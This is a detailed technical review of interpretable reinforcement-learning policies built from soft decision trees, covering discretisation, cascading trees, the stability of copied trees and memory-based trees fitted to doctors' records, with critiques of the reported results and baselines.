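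They did not analyse a neural network on the same chain, so the result cannot show that soft trees are worse suited to Q-learning than other models. It also provides little evidence about larger trees whose leaves and thresholds change together during training. Their experiments do not show how well soft trees suit Q-learning either, because they trained every agent with a policy gradient. Later researchers successfully used soft trees as Q-functions for teams of agents.

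### Turning the soft tree into a hard one

Silva and colleagues discretise a trained tree one node at a time. They keep the largest weight at the node and delete the others. If the remaining weight w_k belongs to variable x_k, the question of which branch is more likely changes from

w·x + b > 0

to

w_k · x_k + b > 0, or x_k > −b / w_k

when w_k is positive. A negative weight reverses the last inequality. Dividing by the weight puts the threshold in the variable's own units, such as radians for an angle. The inverse temperature β drops out because it doesn't affect which side of the threshold a state is on. Finally, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

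Discretisation can reverse a decision by deleting weights. Suppose a node in a cart-pole tree pushes right when 3 × angle + angular velocity is positive. The pole is leaning right by 0.05 radians and swinging back to the left at 0.4 radians per second, so the sum is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25. With a β of 1, the soft node pushes right with probability 0.44, so left is more likely. Discretisation keeps only the angle, which has the larger weight. The test becomes "angle > 0", and the hard node pushes right because the angle is positive.

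The pole is already moving left, and pushing the cart right swings it further left, so the push may carry it past upright. The soft node could brake the swing because its output depended on the angular velocity.

The procedure compares weights but ignores the size of the inputs. In this state, the angle has three times the weight of the velocity but contributes less than half as much to the sum. Multiplying each weight by its variable's typical size before comparing them might keep the velocity instead. The node would then agree with the soft node in this state but not in others, because no single-feature split can reproduce an oblique one everywhere. For example, if the pole leans right by 0.2 radians and swings back at only 0.1, the soft node pushes right, but a node that tests only velocity pushes left.

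Deleting a variable can also leave the threshold far from any value that occurs. Suppose a node tests whether 3 × angle + position − 2 is positive, and the cart spends most of its time near position 2. The −2 cancels the position, so the soft node responds to small changes in the angle. Discretisation deletes the position and leaves the test "angle > 0.67" radians, or about 38 degrees. Episodes end at 12 degrees, so this node would always take the same branch.

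Something similar may have happened in a tree that another post, Silva's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, presents as a near-perfect cart-pole controller. One of the tree's tests is whether the pole's angle is greater than −0.41. If the angle is in radians, as in the standard task, −0.41 is about 23 degrees to the left. The test would then be true for the whole episode, and a reader would gain nothing by trying to interpret it.

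The 2020 procedure also mishandles negative weights. It selects the largest signed weight, so it would choose a weight of 1 over a weight of −5, even though the latter has five times the effect. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that Silva co-wrote, compares absolute values instead. Later work still keeps the largest-weighted variable, for example *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025).

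### Results on four tasks

Silva and colleagues trained balanced soft trees and soft rule lists. A rule list is a lopsided tree in which one branch of each node leads to a leaf and the other to the next rule. They trained all agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in one update. They tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves, lists with 1 to 32 rules and networks with 0 to 32 hidden layers, and reported the best of each kind.

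Two of the tasks, cart-pole and Lunar Lander, are standard exercises. Cart-pole has a maximum return of 500 here, and in Lunar Lander the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. The third task is a simulation in which two drones track two wildfires. Each drone has a copy of the agent and receives six inputs: its distance north and west to each fire, and two yes-or-no values indicating which fire it is closer to. It can move in four directions or do nothing, and the return falls as the distance between drones and fires grows. The fourth task is a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, where three units search for and fight enemies for three minutes. Each unit has 37 inputs and ten possible actions.

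The table gives the average return of each model. Higher is better, including where the numbers are negative.

| | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 ± 0 | 87.7 ± 21.3 | −86.7 ± 9.0 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |
| Soft tree | 500 ± 0 | 97.9 ± 10.5 | −32.0 ± 3.8 | 6.6 ± 1.1 |
| Soft rule list | 500 ± 0 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | 11.3 ± 1.4 |
| Discretised tree | 499.5 ± 0.8 | −88 ± 20.4 | −36.4 ± 2.6 | 4.2 ± 1.6 |
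| Discretised rule list | 414.4 ± 63.9 | −78.4 ± 32.2 | −39.8 ± 1.8 | 0.7 ± 1.3 |
| Hard tree fitted to recorded actions | 66.3 ± 18.5 | −280.9 ± 60.6 | −67.9 ± 7.9 | −3.0 ± 0.0 |

The soft models matched the network on cart-pole and clearly beat it on the wildfire task, and the soft rule list also beat it on StarCraft. On Lunar Lander the soft tree was 10.2 points ahead, but each model had only five training runs, with spreads of 10.5 and 21.3, so this lead could easily be chance.

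The effect of discretisation varied widely between tasks. The cart-pole tree lost half a point out of 500, and the wildfire tree lost 4.4 points. The Lunar Lander tree lost 186 points and ended up far below the network. The StarCraft rule list had been the best model on its task by a wide margin, but after discretisation its score fell from 11.3 to 0.7.

The wildfire inputs are already close to what the agent needs to know, so testing them one at a time loses little. Landing a spacecraft requires combining position, speed and tilt, just as the earlier node had to combine angle and angular velocity. Cart-pole also needs such combinations, but it tolerates a crude policy, as Dahlin and colleagues' three-test hard tree showed.

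It is not entirely clear which cart-pole tree scored 499.5. According to the appendix, the best soft tree had two leaves and therefore a single node. But the hard cart-pole tree shown in full in the paper has two redundant nodes, so it must have come from a larger soft tree.

Later measurements of the loss are consistent with this. When Paleja and colleagues applied the 2020 procedure to a soft tree for a continuous-control version of Lunar Lander, its return fell from 226.4 to −451.6. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also reports major losses on several tasks.

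### What the hard trees revealed

The wildfire tree shows why a readable policy is useful. It checks the distances to the north and west and moves a drone in those directions, never south or east. This works in the simulation because the fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest. However, the agent would be unable to follow a fire that turned back, so nobody should use it where the wind can change. A reader can see this limitation immediately in the tree but could not have found it from the returns alone.

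The StarCraft tree often attacks and never sends units in conflicting directions, which Silva and colleagues interpret as a way to keep the group together. They describe this as the behaviour of their best soft-tree agent, but they are reading the discretised tree. That tree scored 4.2, compared with 6.6 for the soft tree, so at least some of the soft tree's decisions must have differed, and the discretised tree doesn't show which ones.

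The diagrams in the main text are also simpler than what the procedure produces, because Silva and colleagues removed redundant parts by hand for clarity. They put the full versions in an appendix. The full wildfire and StarCraft trees each have one node whose two branches lead to the same action. In the Lunar Lander rule list, the agent can never reach many of the rules because every state matches an earlier one. Removing these parts doesn't change the policy.

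### The paper's claims and its baselines

Silva and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach "equals or outperforms a neural network on all domains". This is a fair summary of the soft trees' average returns, but it isn't true of the discretised trees, which are the ones people can read. The discretised tree beat the network on the wildfire task, practically tied with it on cart-pole, and lost on the other two tasks. Silva and colleagues also call the discretised trees for cart-pole and Lunar Lander competitive with the best network in the body of the paper, but on Lunar Lander the tree scored −88 and the network scored 87.7.

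The abstract also claims rewards up to seven times as high as those of a hard tree fitted to a fixed batch of data. That figure comes from cart-pole, where the scores were 499.5 and 66.3, a ratio of about 7.5. The paper gives a threefold improvement for Lunar Lander, but this is a ratio of two negative scores, −280.9 and −88, and has no clear meaning. Adding 300 points to both scores would make them 19.1 and 212, an elevenfold improvement.

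The fitted tree was also a weak baseline. In his post, Silva describes fitting a tree to 15 perfect cart-pole demonstrations from a network, or 7,500 states if each lasted the full 500 steps. The pole would have been close to upright in nearly all of those states, so the tree had few chances to learn how to recover from a mistake. Dahlin and colleagues' far more successful hard trees learned from about 20 times as many states.

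Paleja and colleagues measured how the choice of training data affects a hard tree's score on their version of Lunar Lander. A tree fitted to an expert's recorded actions scored −285.5, while a tree trained with DAgger scored 184.7 with an eighth as many leaves. DAgger runs the tree being trained, records the actions the expert would have taken in the states the tree reaches, and adds them to the training data.

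The neural networks were weak too. On cart-pole and Lunar Lander, the best network had no hidden layers, so it could only compute a weighted sum of the inputs for each action. With two actions, as in cart-pole, this amounts to a single sigmoid of a weighted sum, which is almost exactly what a soft tree with one node and two firm leaves computes. The best soft tree for cart-pole had one node, so the two models that tied at 500 were nearly identical.

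On Lunar Lander, the best soft tree had 32 leaves and was compared with this linear network. Larger networks did worse, but Silva and colleagues varied only the number of hidden layers. They kept each layer as wide as the input, at eight units on Lunar Lander and six on the wildfire task. Stacking up to 32 such narrow layers makes a network hard to train and adds little capacity. They did not try networks with one or two wide layers, which are more common. Their finding that networks succeed only with a narrow range of architectures applies to this unusual set.

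On Paleja and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, a network with 110 parameters scored 231.6, one with 222 scored 288.7, and one with 68,610 scored 298.5. These scores are not directly comparable with 87.7, because their agent sets the engines' power continuously instead of choosing from a few actions. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the 2020 network was far from the best available. The same is true of the 2020 soft tree, since Paleja and colleagues' soft tree scored 226.4 with only eight leaves.

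The experiments therefore show that soft trees can learn these tasks directly from rewards, without copying a neural network, but not that they perform as well as good neural networks.

### Testing the trees on people

Silva and colleagues also tested whether people could use the trees, which few studies of this kind do. They gave 15 participants an online questionnaire with three models for cart-pole: a discretised tree, a discretised rule list and a simplified neural network. For each model, participants worked out which action it would choose in five states. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers also timed them.

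Participants rated both the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network for usability and interpretability, and they finished significantly faster with both. For completion time, the test statistic was 26. The maximum for 15 people and three models is 30, which would require every participant's times to put the models in the same order. The order was therefore nearly unanimous, which makes the small sample less of a concern.

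The network in the study was not one of the trained agents. Silva and colleagues had binarised its weights so that each unit used just one input, which spared participants the arithmetic. When they were shown the full network after the questionnaire, participants consistently said that they would have given up if they'd had to use it. The simplification therefore favoured the network, and the trees still won. But it also meant that the study compared two working controllers with a network that, Silva writes in his post, "would perform terribly" on cart-pole.

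Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how often participants predicted the right action. Participants could have found a model easy to follow, or answered quickly, and still been wrong. The tasks also required only following a given state through the model. Participants did not have to describe the agent's general behavior, find a flaw in it or decide whether to trust the agent, all of which a reader of the wildfire tree could do.

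Cart-pole was also the most favourable choice of task, because its discretised tree, which is the version people read, behaves almost as well as the soft one. Had the task been Lunar Lander, people would have read a policy that crashes.

No participant in the study saw a soft tree, so the results provide no evidence that anyone can read the model that learned the task. They do support the view, which few people would dispute, that small hard trees are easier to use than even a simplified network. To predict the action of a soft cart-pole tree with four leaves, a participant would have had to work out three weighted sums and then average over four paths. Three years later, Paleja and colleagues described both soft trees and neural networks as uninterpretable black boxes.

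## Cascading trees, and whether repeated runs give the same explanation

Discretisation keeps only one variable at each node, so it does the most harm when the right action depends on a combination of variables. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues proposed the cascading decision tree, a soft tree that first computes a few such combinations and then uses them to choose an action.

They also trained trees several times on the same recordings of an agent and got a different tree each time. They concluded that a tree trained to copy an agent explains that agent poorly. If they are right, the problem affects every study that interprets such a tree, including the Mario study.

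### Two small trees in a row

The design came from a hand-written controller for Lunar Lander in the code of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement-learning tasks. The controller calculates two numbers, "angle-to-do" and "hover-to-do", from the eight inputs, using different formulas in different situations. It then uses only these two numbers to choose an action. When Ding and colleagues drew the controller as a single decision tree, the part that chooses the action appeared on several branches.

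A cascading tree stores that part once. Its first half, the feature tree, sends the state x through ordinary soft nodes to a leaf. Instead of action probabilities, the leaf holds m sets of weights, each of which gives one combination of the inputs:

f_j = u_j · x, for j = 1, …, m

The second half, the decision tree, is a soft tree that takes the short list f as input instead of x. Its nodes compute σ(v · f + c), and its leaves hold fixed action probabilities. Each leaf of the feature tree has its own combinations, but they all share one decision tree. When the agent acts, it uses only the most likely leaf of each half, so the decision follows a single path through the two trees.

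In the earlier cart-pole example, discretisation broke up the sum 3 × angle + angular velocity. A cascading tree could store this sum as a single variable f, and one decision node could then push right when f is positive. Discretising this node does no damage, because its only variable, f, already combines the angle and the velocity.

The design doesn't let a tree express anything new. With two combinations, a decision node computes

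v₁(u₁ · x) + v₂(u₂ · x) + c = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂) · x + c

which is an ordinary oblique split on the original inputs. A cascading tree with two levels in each half, written 2+2, is therefore a depth-4 soft tree in which the four lower subtrees share their leaves and many of their weights. If both trees average over all their leaves, the unrestricted depth-4 tree can represent every policy that the cascading tree can.

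### When the design saves parameters

With k inputs, m combinations, A actions, and depths d₁ and d₂ for the two halves, a cascading tree has this many parameters:

(2^d₁ − 1)(k + 1) + 2^d₁ · m · k + (2^d₂ − 1)(m + 1) + 2^d₂ · A

The terms count the inner nodes and leaves of the feature tree, then the inner nodes and leaves of the decision tree. Adding a level roughly doubles the size of a plain soft tree, but in a cascading tree it doubles only one of the two trees, so the saving in parameters grows with depth. On Lunar Lander, with two combinations, a 3+3 cascading tree has 244 parameters and a depth-6 soft tree has 823. *CDT*'s appendix gives a saving of 35% for a depth-5 example, but the correct figure is 45% because the printed count for the soft tree is too low.

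In small trees the saving can disappear. On cart-pole, a 1+2 tree has 38 parameters and a depth-3 soft tree has 51, but a 2+1 tree has 54. Every leaf of the feature tree needs its own m · k weights, so an extra level adds more parameters there than in the decision tree. Ding and colleagues give a rule of thumb that counts only one set of combinations for the whole tree. Under this rule, m combinations save parameters over M oblique nodes if m < M · k / (M + k). For the seven nodes of a depth-3 cart-pole tree, the limit is about 2.5, so two combinations should save parameters in the 2+1 tree too, but they don't.

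Fewer parameters also don't mean less work for a reader. Following one decision through a depth-4 soft tree for cart-pole takes four weighted sums of four inputs, or 16 multiplications. A 2+2 tree takes 20 multiplications, with eight in the feature tree, eight to compute the two combinations of inputs, and four in the decision tree. The 2+2 tree is easier to read only if the combinations mean something, because the reader can then name them once and use those names throughout the decision tree.

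### Copies before and after discretisation

Ding and colleagues first trained both kinds of tree to imitate hand-written controllers rather than neural networks, so fidelity here means agreement with the controller. They recorded 10,000 episodes of the controllers on cart-pole and 10,000 on Lunar Lander, and trained each tree five times.

On cart-pole, where the maximum return is 500, they got these averages:

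| Tree | Parameters | Fidelity (%) | Return | Fidelity when discretised (%) | Return when discretised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, depth 2 | 23 | 94.1 | 500 | 49.7 | 39.9 |
| Soft, depth 3 | 51 | 94.5 | 500 | 50.0 | 42.5 |
| Soft, depth 4 | 107 | 94.3 | 500 | 50.1 | 40.4 |
| Cascading, 1+2 | 38 | 95.4 | 500 | 83.8 | 497.8 |
| Cascading, 2+1 | 54 | 95.6 | 500 | 89.0 | 500 |
| Cascading, 2+2 | 64 | 96.6 | 500 | 81.9 | 488.8 |

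After discretisation, the plain soft trees matched the controller about as often as random guessing would, while the cascading trees still balanced the pole almost perfectly. But the two kinds of tree were not simplified in the same way. Discretising the 2+2 tree reduces its parameter count from 64 to 52, which is exactly the saving from cutting each of its six inner nodes down to one variable and a threshold. All 32 weights that combine the inputs remain, so the discretised cascading tree still makes oblique splits on the original inputs, whereas the discretised soft tree tests one raw input at a time. A fairer comparison would have included a soft tree with hard branches and full weighted sums, but the results include no such tree.

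The plain soft trees may also have done worse because Ding and colleagues used Silva and colleagues' 2020 procedure, which can discard the most important variable if its weight is negative. This does less harm in a cascading tree, because the variable that is kept is itself a combination of inputs and may include the important one. Silva and colleagues' own discretised cart-pole tree scored 499.5, so a drop to about 40 is not inevitable.

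On Lunar Lander, both kinds of tree got much worse:

| Tree | Parameters | Fidelity (%) | Return | Fidelity when discretised (%) | Return when discretised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, depth 4 | 199 | 85.4 | 58.2 ± 246.1 | 54.8 | −237.1 |
| Soft, depth 5 | 407 | 87.6 | 191.3 ± 143.8 | 51.6 | −93.7 |
| Soft, depth 6 | 823 | 88.7 | 193.4 ± 161.4 | 60.2 | −172.4 |
| Soft, depth 7 | 1,655 | 88.9 | 194.2 ± 138.8 | 62.7 | −233.4 |
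| Cascading, 2+2 | 116 | 88.2 | 107.4 ± 190.7 | 64.4 | −229.7 |
| Cascading, 2+3 | 144 | 88.3 | 168.5 ± 169.0 | 35.9 | −130.2 |
| Cascading, 3+2 | 216 | 90.4 | 199.5 ± 123.7 | 64.6 | 7.1 |
| Cascading, 3+3 | 244 | 90.4 | 173.0 ± 124.5 | 46.8 | −210.5 |

Discretisation reduced the best cascading tree's return by 192 points and the best soft tree's by 428. Their returns before discretisation differed by five points, which is not meaningful given how much those returns vary. The fidelity results are more convincing, because the 3+2 tree matched the controller slightly more often than a soft tree with more than seven times as many parameters. A cascading tree is a restricted soft tree, so its advantage over a soft tree of equal depth can't come from greater expressiveness. Sharing one decision tree across all states probably makes training easier, because every state helps to adjust it.

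Ding and colleagues also discretised the feature tree and the decision tree separately. In six of the seven cascading trees, discretising the decision tree lowered fidelity more. One would expect this if every state passes through the same few decision nodes, since a bad threshold there affects every state. The exception was the 3+2 tree on Lunar Lander, which still had a return of 150.8 when only its decision tree was discretised.

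Cascading trees needed far fewer parameters than plain soft trees for similar fidelity on Lunar Lander, but not on cart-pole, contrary to the paper's claim that they always do. The smallest tree tested on cart-pole was a plain soft tree of depth 2. It got the maximum return, and its fidelity was only 1.3 points below that of the smallest cascading tree.

### Measuring how much the copies differ

A copy can have high fidelity and still be one of many equally good copies with different nodes. Ding and colleagues therefore measured stability by comparing the weights of trees trained in the same way on the same data. They scaled the weights at each node, paired each node with the most similar node in the other tree, and averaged the differences in both directions. For a tree L with M inner nodes and a tree X with N inner nodes, the distance is

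D(L, X) = (1/2N) · Σₙ minₘ ‖lₘ − xₙ‖₁ + (1/2M) · Σₘ minₙ ‖lₘ − xₙ‖₁

where lₘ and xₙ are the nodes' weights and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. (The paper describes M and N as numbers of trees, but the formula seems to make sense only for numbers of nodes.) A distance of 0 means that every node has an exact match in the other tree. For comparison, they also measured the distance from each copy to random trees. On Lunar Lander they had the controller in the form of a tree, so they could measure the distance to that as well.

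| Copied tree | Distance to another copy | Distance to a random tree | Distance to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, soft, depth 3 | 0.21 | 0.90 | not measured |
| Cart-pole, cascading, 1+2 | 0.07 | 1.05 | not measured |
| Cart-pole, cascading, 2+2 | 0.19 | 1.03 | not measured |
| Lunar Lander, soft, depth 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Lunar Lander, cascading, 2+2 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
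| Lunar Lander, cascading, 3+3 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On cart-pole, the soft-tree copies were about four times closer to each other than to random trees, so they look fairly stable. On Lunar Lander, they were less than twice as close. Cascading trees were more stable than soft trees on cart-pole when they were small, but no more stable on Lunar Lander.

The last column is the most damaging, although Ding and colleagues don't use it in their argument. The copies of the Lunar Lander controller were about as far from the controller as from random trees, and the 3+3 copies were slightly further away. Here the true explanation was available because the controller was handwritten, but the copies' weights did not resemble it.

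The appendix to *CDT* compares explanations more directly, using three depth-5 soft trees that matched the Lunar Lander controller in 95.9%, 97.9% and 97.8% of test states. (The main results give only 87.6% for this depth, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Ding and colleagues scored each input's importance in three ways. They summed the weights along the most likely path, summed them again with each node weighted by its branch probability, and took the derivative of the tree's output with respect to each input. They ran all three trees on the same recorded episode, so the states were the same for each tree. The importance scores still differed considerably between trees with all three methods.

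Ding and colleagues argue from these results that copied trees are not suitable for interpreting the original agent, for two reasons. First, discretisation usually makes the copy much worse, so the readable version no longer represents the agent. Second, repeated training produces trees with different decision paths and different important inputs, so the explanation depends on which run the reader sees. The first reason applies to discretisation rather than to copying, since the soft copies of the cart-pole controller all got the maximum return.

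### Different weights, same decisions

Two trees can have very different weights and make identical decisions. Changing the sign of a node's weights and bias swaps its left and right probabilities, and swapping its two subtrees as well restores the original policy. A node with scaled weights of 0.75 for the angle and 0.25 for the angular velocity then becomes one with −0.75 and −0.25. If one tree has only the original node and another has only the flipped one, the trees agree in every state, but D is 2, the largest distance possible if the absolute weights at each node add up to 1.

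Unused nodes cause the same problem. A depth-3 tree has seven inner nodes, but one good oblique split is nearly enough for cart-pole. When both branches of a node lead to the same action probabilities, its weights have no effect and receive no gradient. These weights may still be close to their random initial values, but they count as much towards D as the weights at the root.

The measure can also make different trees look similar. It ignores the leaves, so two trees with identical nodes but opposite actions at every leaf have a distance of 0. It also ignores where a node is in the tree, even though a test at the root affects every state and the same test near the bottom affects only a few.

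The fidelity figures give a better idea of how much the copies' behaviour can differ. If two trees are tested on the same states and each disagrees with the controller in 5.5% of them, the trees can disagree with each other in at most 11%. The depth-3 soft copies on cart-pole must therefore agree with each other in at least about 89% of states. The depth-4 copies on Lunar Lander are only guaranteed to agree in about 71%, so some of the instability there could reflect real differences in behaviour. But any two of the three trees in the appendix must agree in at least 93% of states, and their importance scores still differed.

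Some of that difference comes from the scoring. Adding up weights along a path gives a different score when a node's signs are reversed, even though the policy stays the same. The derivative doesn't have this flaw, because it depends only on the tree's output. Two trees with different derivatives are different functions, but they can still choose the same actions, because one may switch gradually from "left" to "right" and the other abruptly at the same place.

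There are better ways to compare trees. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) uses the Rand index, which counts how often two trees agree about whether a pair of examples belongs in the same leaf:

Rand index = (pairs together in both trees + pairs apart in both trees) / (all pairs)

Reversing a node's signs and swapping its subtrees leaves this score unchanged. Hard trees can be compared exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that inspecting the leaves of two decision trees is enough to determine in polynomial time whether they compute the same function. With single-feature splits, each leaf covers a box of states, so a program only has to check that any two overlapping boxes, one from each tree, lead to the same action. Two depth-3 trees have 64 such pairs of boxes to check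 for overlap.

### What a copy can't reveal

Different weights can encode the same policy, but this doesn't fully answer the concern that copied trees give different explanations from run to run. A diagram of a soft tree shows its weights. If equally faithful copies have different weights, readers need to know which features of the diagram would reappear in another training run.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports the closest later test, which used neural networks instead of soft trees. Gross, Betten and Spieker trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal taxi driver that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, which constructs every state an agent can reach, they showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically. They then ranked the ten inputs by their influence on each network's output. Only 21 of the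 82 networks shared their ranking with any other network.

The rankings that Gross and colleagues print differ mostly in the less important inputs, and fuel is always second or third. All of them put "done" first. Its name suggests a flag that marks the end of an episode, and it is hard to see how that would help a taxi choose its next move. This odd result may be due more to ranking inputs by derivatives than to the networks themselves.

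Recording the behaviour of any of these 82 networks would give the same states and actions, so a tree trained to copy one would copy the other 81 equally well. Even if every training run produces the same tree, that tree can't show whether the networks use their inputs differently. It can describe what an agent does in the recorded states, but not how the agent arrives at those actions, because the recordings don't contain that information.

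Those hidden differences can matter when the task changes. Gross and colleagues took five of the networks that behaved identically on five jobs and tested them on seven. The networks' probabilities of finishing were 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94, differences that nobody could have predicted from a copy made on the original five-job task.

### Making copies more stable

The amount of instability depends on the copying method. Ding and colleagues cite a stability test from *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), in which Bastani, Kim and Bastani copied a model that predicts diabetes risk into hard trees. For each split, their method generates new inputs that would reach that node and labels them with the original model. They made ten trees and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same variable and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of the nodes matched, against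 22% for an older method. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%.

*Approximation Trees* (2018) turns this into a stopping rule. It treats an explanation as spurious if chance could change it while the prediction stays the same, and uses a statistical test to decide when there is enough generated data to choose the same splits every time. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) extends the approach to rule lists and symbolic formulas. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) makes the tree more stable by finding the best split on each of many generated samples and using the most consistent one.

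These methods address variation in the training data, but the trees in *CDT* all learned from the same 10,000 episodes. Their differences more likely came from random starting weights and the order of the training examples, so collecting more episodes wouldn't necessarily remove those differences. A researcher could get the same tree each time by starting every run from the same weights, but the choice of weights would still be arbitrary.

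Another approach is to simplify the original model. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) penalises a network during training if a small decision tree can't imitate it. With a strong penalty on an artificial dataset, seven of ten independent runs produced trees with the same structure, and the other three produced similar trees. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. This method requires changing the network, so it doesn't help with an agent that is already trained.

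### Trees that are the policy

When a tree chooses the agent's actions itself, it cannot be an inaccurate approximation of another model, because there is no other model. Ding and colleagues trained soft and cascading trees to choose actions using PPO, the policy-gradient method that Silva and colleagues had used. PPO needs an estimate of future reward during training, which a neural network supplied in every case, but that network is not used to choose actions after training.

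The cart-pole experiments used a depth-3 soft tree, a 2+2 cascading tree and a network with 128 hidden units. The Lunar Lander experiments used a depth-4 soft tree, a 3+3 cascading tree and a network with the same number of hidden units. Each model was trained three times. Cascading trees learned from fewer episodes than soft trees and reached higher returns, but the networks, which had at least six times as many parameters, could learn faster still. By the paper's formulas, the cascading trees were larger than the soft trees, with 64 parameters to 51 on cart-pole and 244 to 199 on Lunar Lander. A little of their advantage may therefore come from size.

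Deeper trees of both kinds generally learned faster and reached higher final returns, though depth made less difference to cascading trees. For plain soft trees, the depth that improves performance also makes the tree harder to read, because each extra level doubles the size of the diagram. On Mountain Car, results varied more between runs because the agent rarely gets a useful reward, but some cascading trees became nearly optimal.

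Half of these experiments rescaled the inputs to a common range, which makes weights easier to compare. To find the right scale, Ding and colleagues used 3,000 episodes from a well-trained policy, which someone facing a new task wouldn't have. They also ran every task without rescaling and report that rescaling sometimes made a large difference to learning.

The clearest result is a 1+2 cascading tree for cart-pole. Its combinations weighted the pole's angle and angular velocity much more heavily than the cart's position and speed. Ignoring the small weights, Ding and colleagues reduced the tree to a single rule with a positive weight w: push left if w × angle + angular velocity is negative, and right otherwise. A known hand-written solution has the same form, with w = 3. The agent found this rule from rewards alone, and a person could recognise it in the tree.

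The rule is still an approximation of the tree. An agent that ignored the cart's position could balance the pole while the cart drifted off the end of the track, which also ends the episode, so the small weights may be necessary. Ding and colleagues don't report how well the simplified rule performs. The diagrams in their main text show the discretised trees, while the learning curves measure the performance of the soft versions. The difference in performance is probably small on cart-pole, given how well the copied cascading trees performed after discretisation, but it could be large on Lunar Lander.

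On Mountain Car, the tree learned a combination of position and velocity. Ding and colleagues suggest that this combination may estimate the car's future or past position, which is plausible because position plus a multiple of velocity gives the car's position some steps later if its velocity stays constant. They still found this tree harder to interpret than the cart-pole one. On Lunar Lander, they pointed out sensible combinations, such as the craft's angle with its angular speed, but did not reduce the tree to a rule.

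Ding and colleagues tested stability only for copies, so their results don't show whether repeated PPO runs produce similar trees. There is some reason to doubt that they do. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a single-author preprint, Liu (2026) trained eight neural networks separately on cart-pole and summarised each as a set of if-then rules over the same grid of states. The rule sets of any two networks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical. But on new states the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would give with two actions. The rule sets looked alike partly because the grid was coarse.

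Instability means something different when the tree is itself the agent. Trees from separate PPO runs are different agents, and each can be an exact account of its own agent, whereas two copies of one agent with different weights are competing explanations that a reader cannot choose between. To judge whether a particular controller is safe to use, a reader can study its tree and ignore the others. But the reader has to start again if somebody retrains the agent, and a rule in one tree may be specific to that agent rather than required by the task.

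## Modelling doctors' decisions with trees that have memory

A doctor already has a policy, so putting it in readable form means training a tree to imitate the doctor's recorded decisions, whereas a tree trained by PPO can be the policy itself. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fitted soft trees to such records and gave them a memory, because a doctor's choice depends on earlier visits as well as the current one.

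This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. There is no reward, and the tree never treats anyone. Training only makes the recorded action more probable, so a perfect copy would repeat the doctors' mistakes. The result is still a policy and has the same readability problems as any other soft tree, but researchers can't let it act and measure its return, or find out what the doctors would have done in a state missing from the records. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless favour imitation over learning a reward-maximising policy from medical records, partly because such a policy is hard to evaluate when it differs greatly from what doctors did.

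### How the tree remembers

At each visit the tree receives the current observations z and a list of numbers h that summarises earlier visits. An inner node computes

p = σ(w · z + u · h + b)

where w and u are the weights for the observations and the summary. Each leaf stores action probabilities, a prediction of the next visit's observations, and a new summary. The most likely leaf supplies both the action and the summary, and the same tree runs again at the next visit.

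In the version that Pace and colleagues used for real patients, the summary stored at a leaf is fixed. All it can pass on is which leaf the patient reached last time, but that is enough to count visits. In one of their datasets, which they simulated, the doctor treats a patient if any of the last three tests was positive. Four leaves could follow this rule:

| Test now | Previous leaf | New leaf | Action |
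|---|---|---|---|
| positive | any | A | treat |
| negative | A | B | treat |
| negative | B | C | treat |
| negative | C or D | D | don't treat |

A patient with one positive test passes through A, B and C, gets three treatments, and ends up in D. Pace and colleagues had trouble training this kind of memory on the simulated data, so for that data they let the new summary depend on the old one too.

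### How the tree grows

Training starts with a tree of depth 2. The algorithm replaces a leaf with an inner node and two new leaves, trains the new parts, and keeps the split only if predictions improve on held-out patients. İrsoy and colleagues used the same test in 2012. The new leaves start as copies of the old one, with slight noise added so that they don't stay identical. When no further split helps, the algorithm retrains the whole tree and removes branches with an average path probability below 0.05.

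Trained on records of Alzheimer's patients, the trees grew to an average depth of 3.3 and had about 40% fewer parameters than full trees of the same depth. With half the data, their average depth was 2.4. Pace and colleagues call the training "temperamental" and restarted runs that made little early progress. They averaged their scores over five runs but didn't report whether the five trees looked alike, a natural question given the stability results for cascading trees.

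### What the reader sees

Pace and colleagues criticise cascading trees for basing decisions on unintuitive variables, and they wanted every threshold to apply to something a doctor measures. The history summary is exactly the kind of variable they object to. Their answer is to remove it from the drawing. For a given patient at a given visit, h is known, so u · h is just a number, and they add it to the bias:

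b′ = b + u · h

They then discretise the node as Silva and colleagues did, so the observation with the largest weight, w_max, gets the threshold −b′/w_max.

No displayed node therefore splits on the summary, but the nodes' thresholds change with the patient's history. Suppose a node has a weight of 2 on temperature and a bias of −1, with temperature measured in standard deviations from the average. The threshold is 0.2 if a patient's history adds 0.6 to the bias, and 0.8 if it subtracts 0.6. A reader can see that the second patient needs a higher temperature to take the same branch, but not what in that patient's history raised the threshold.

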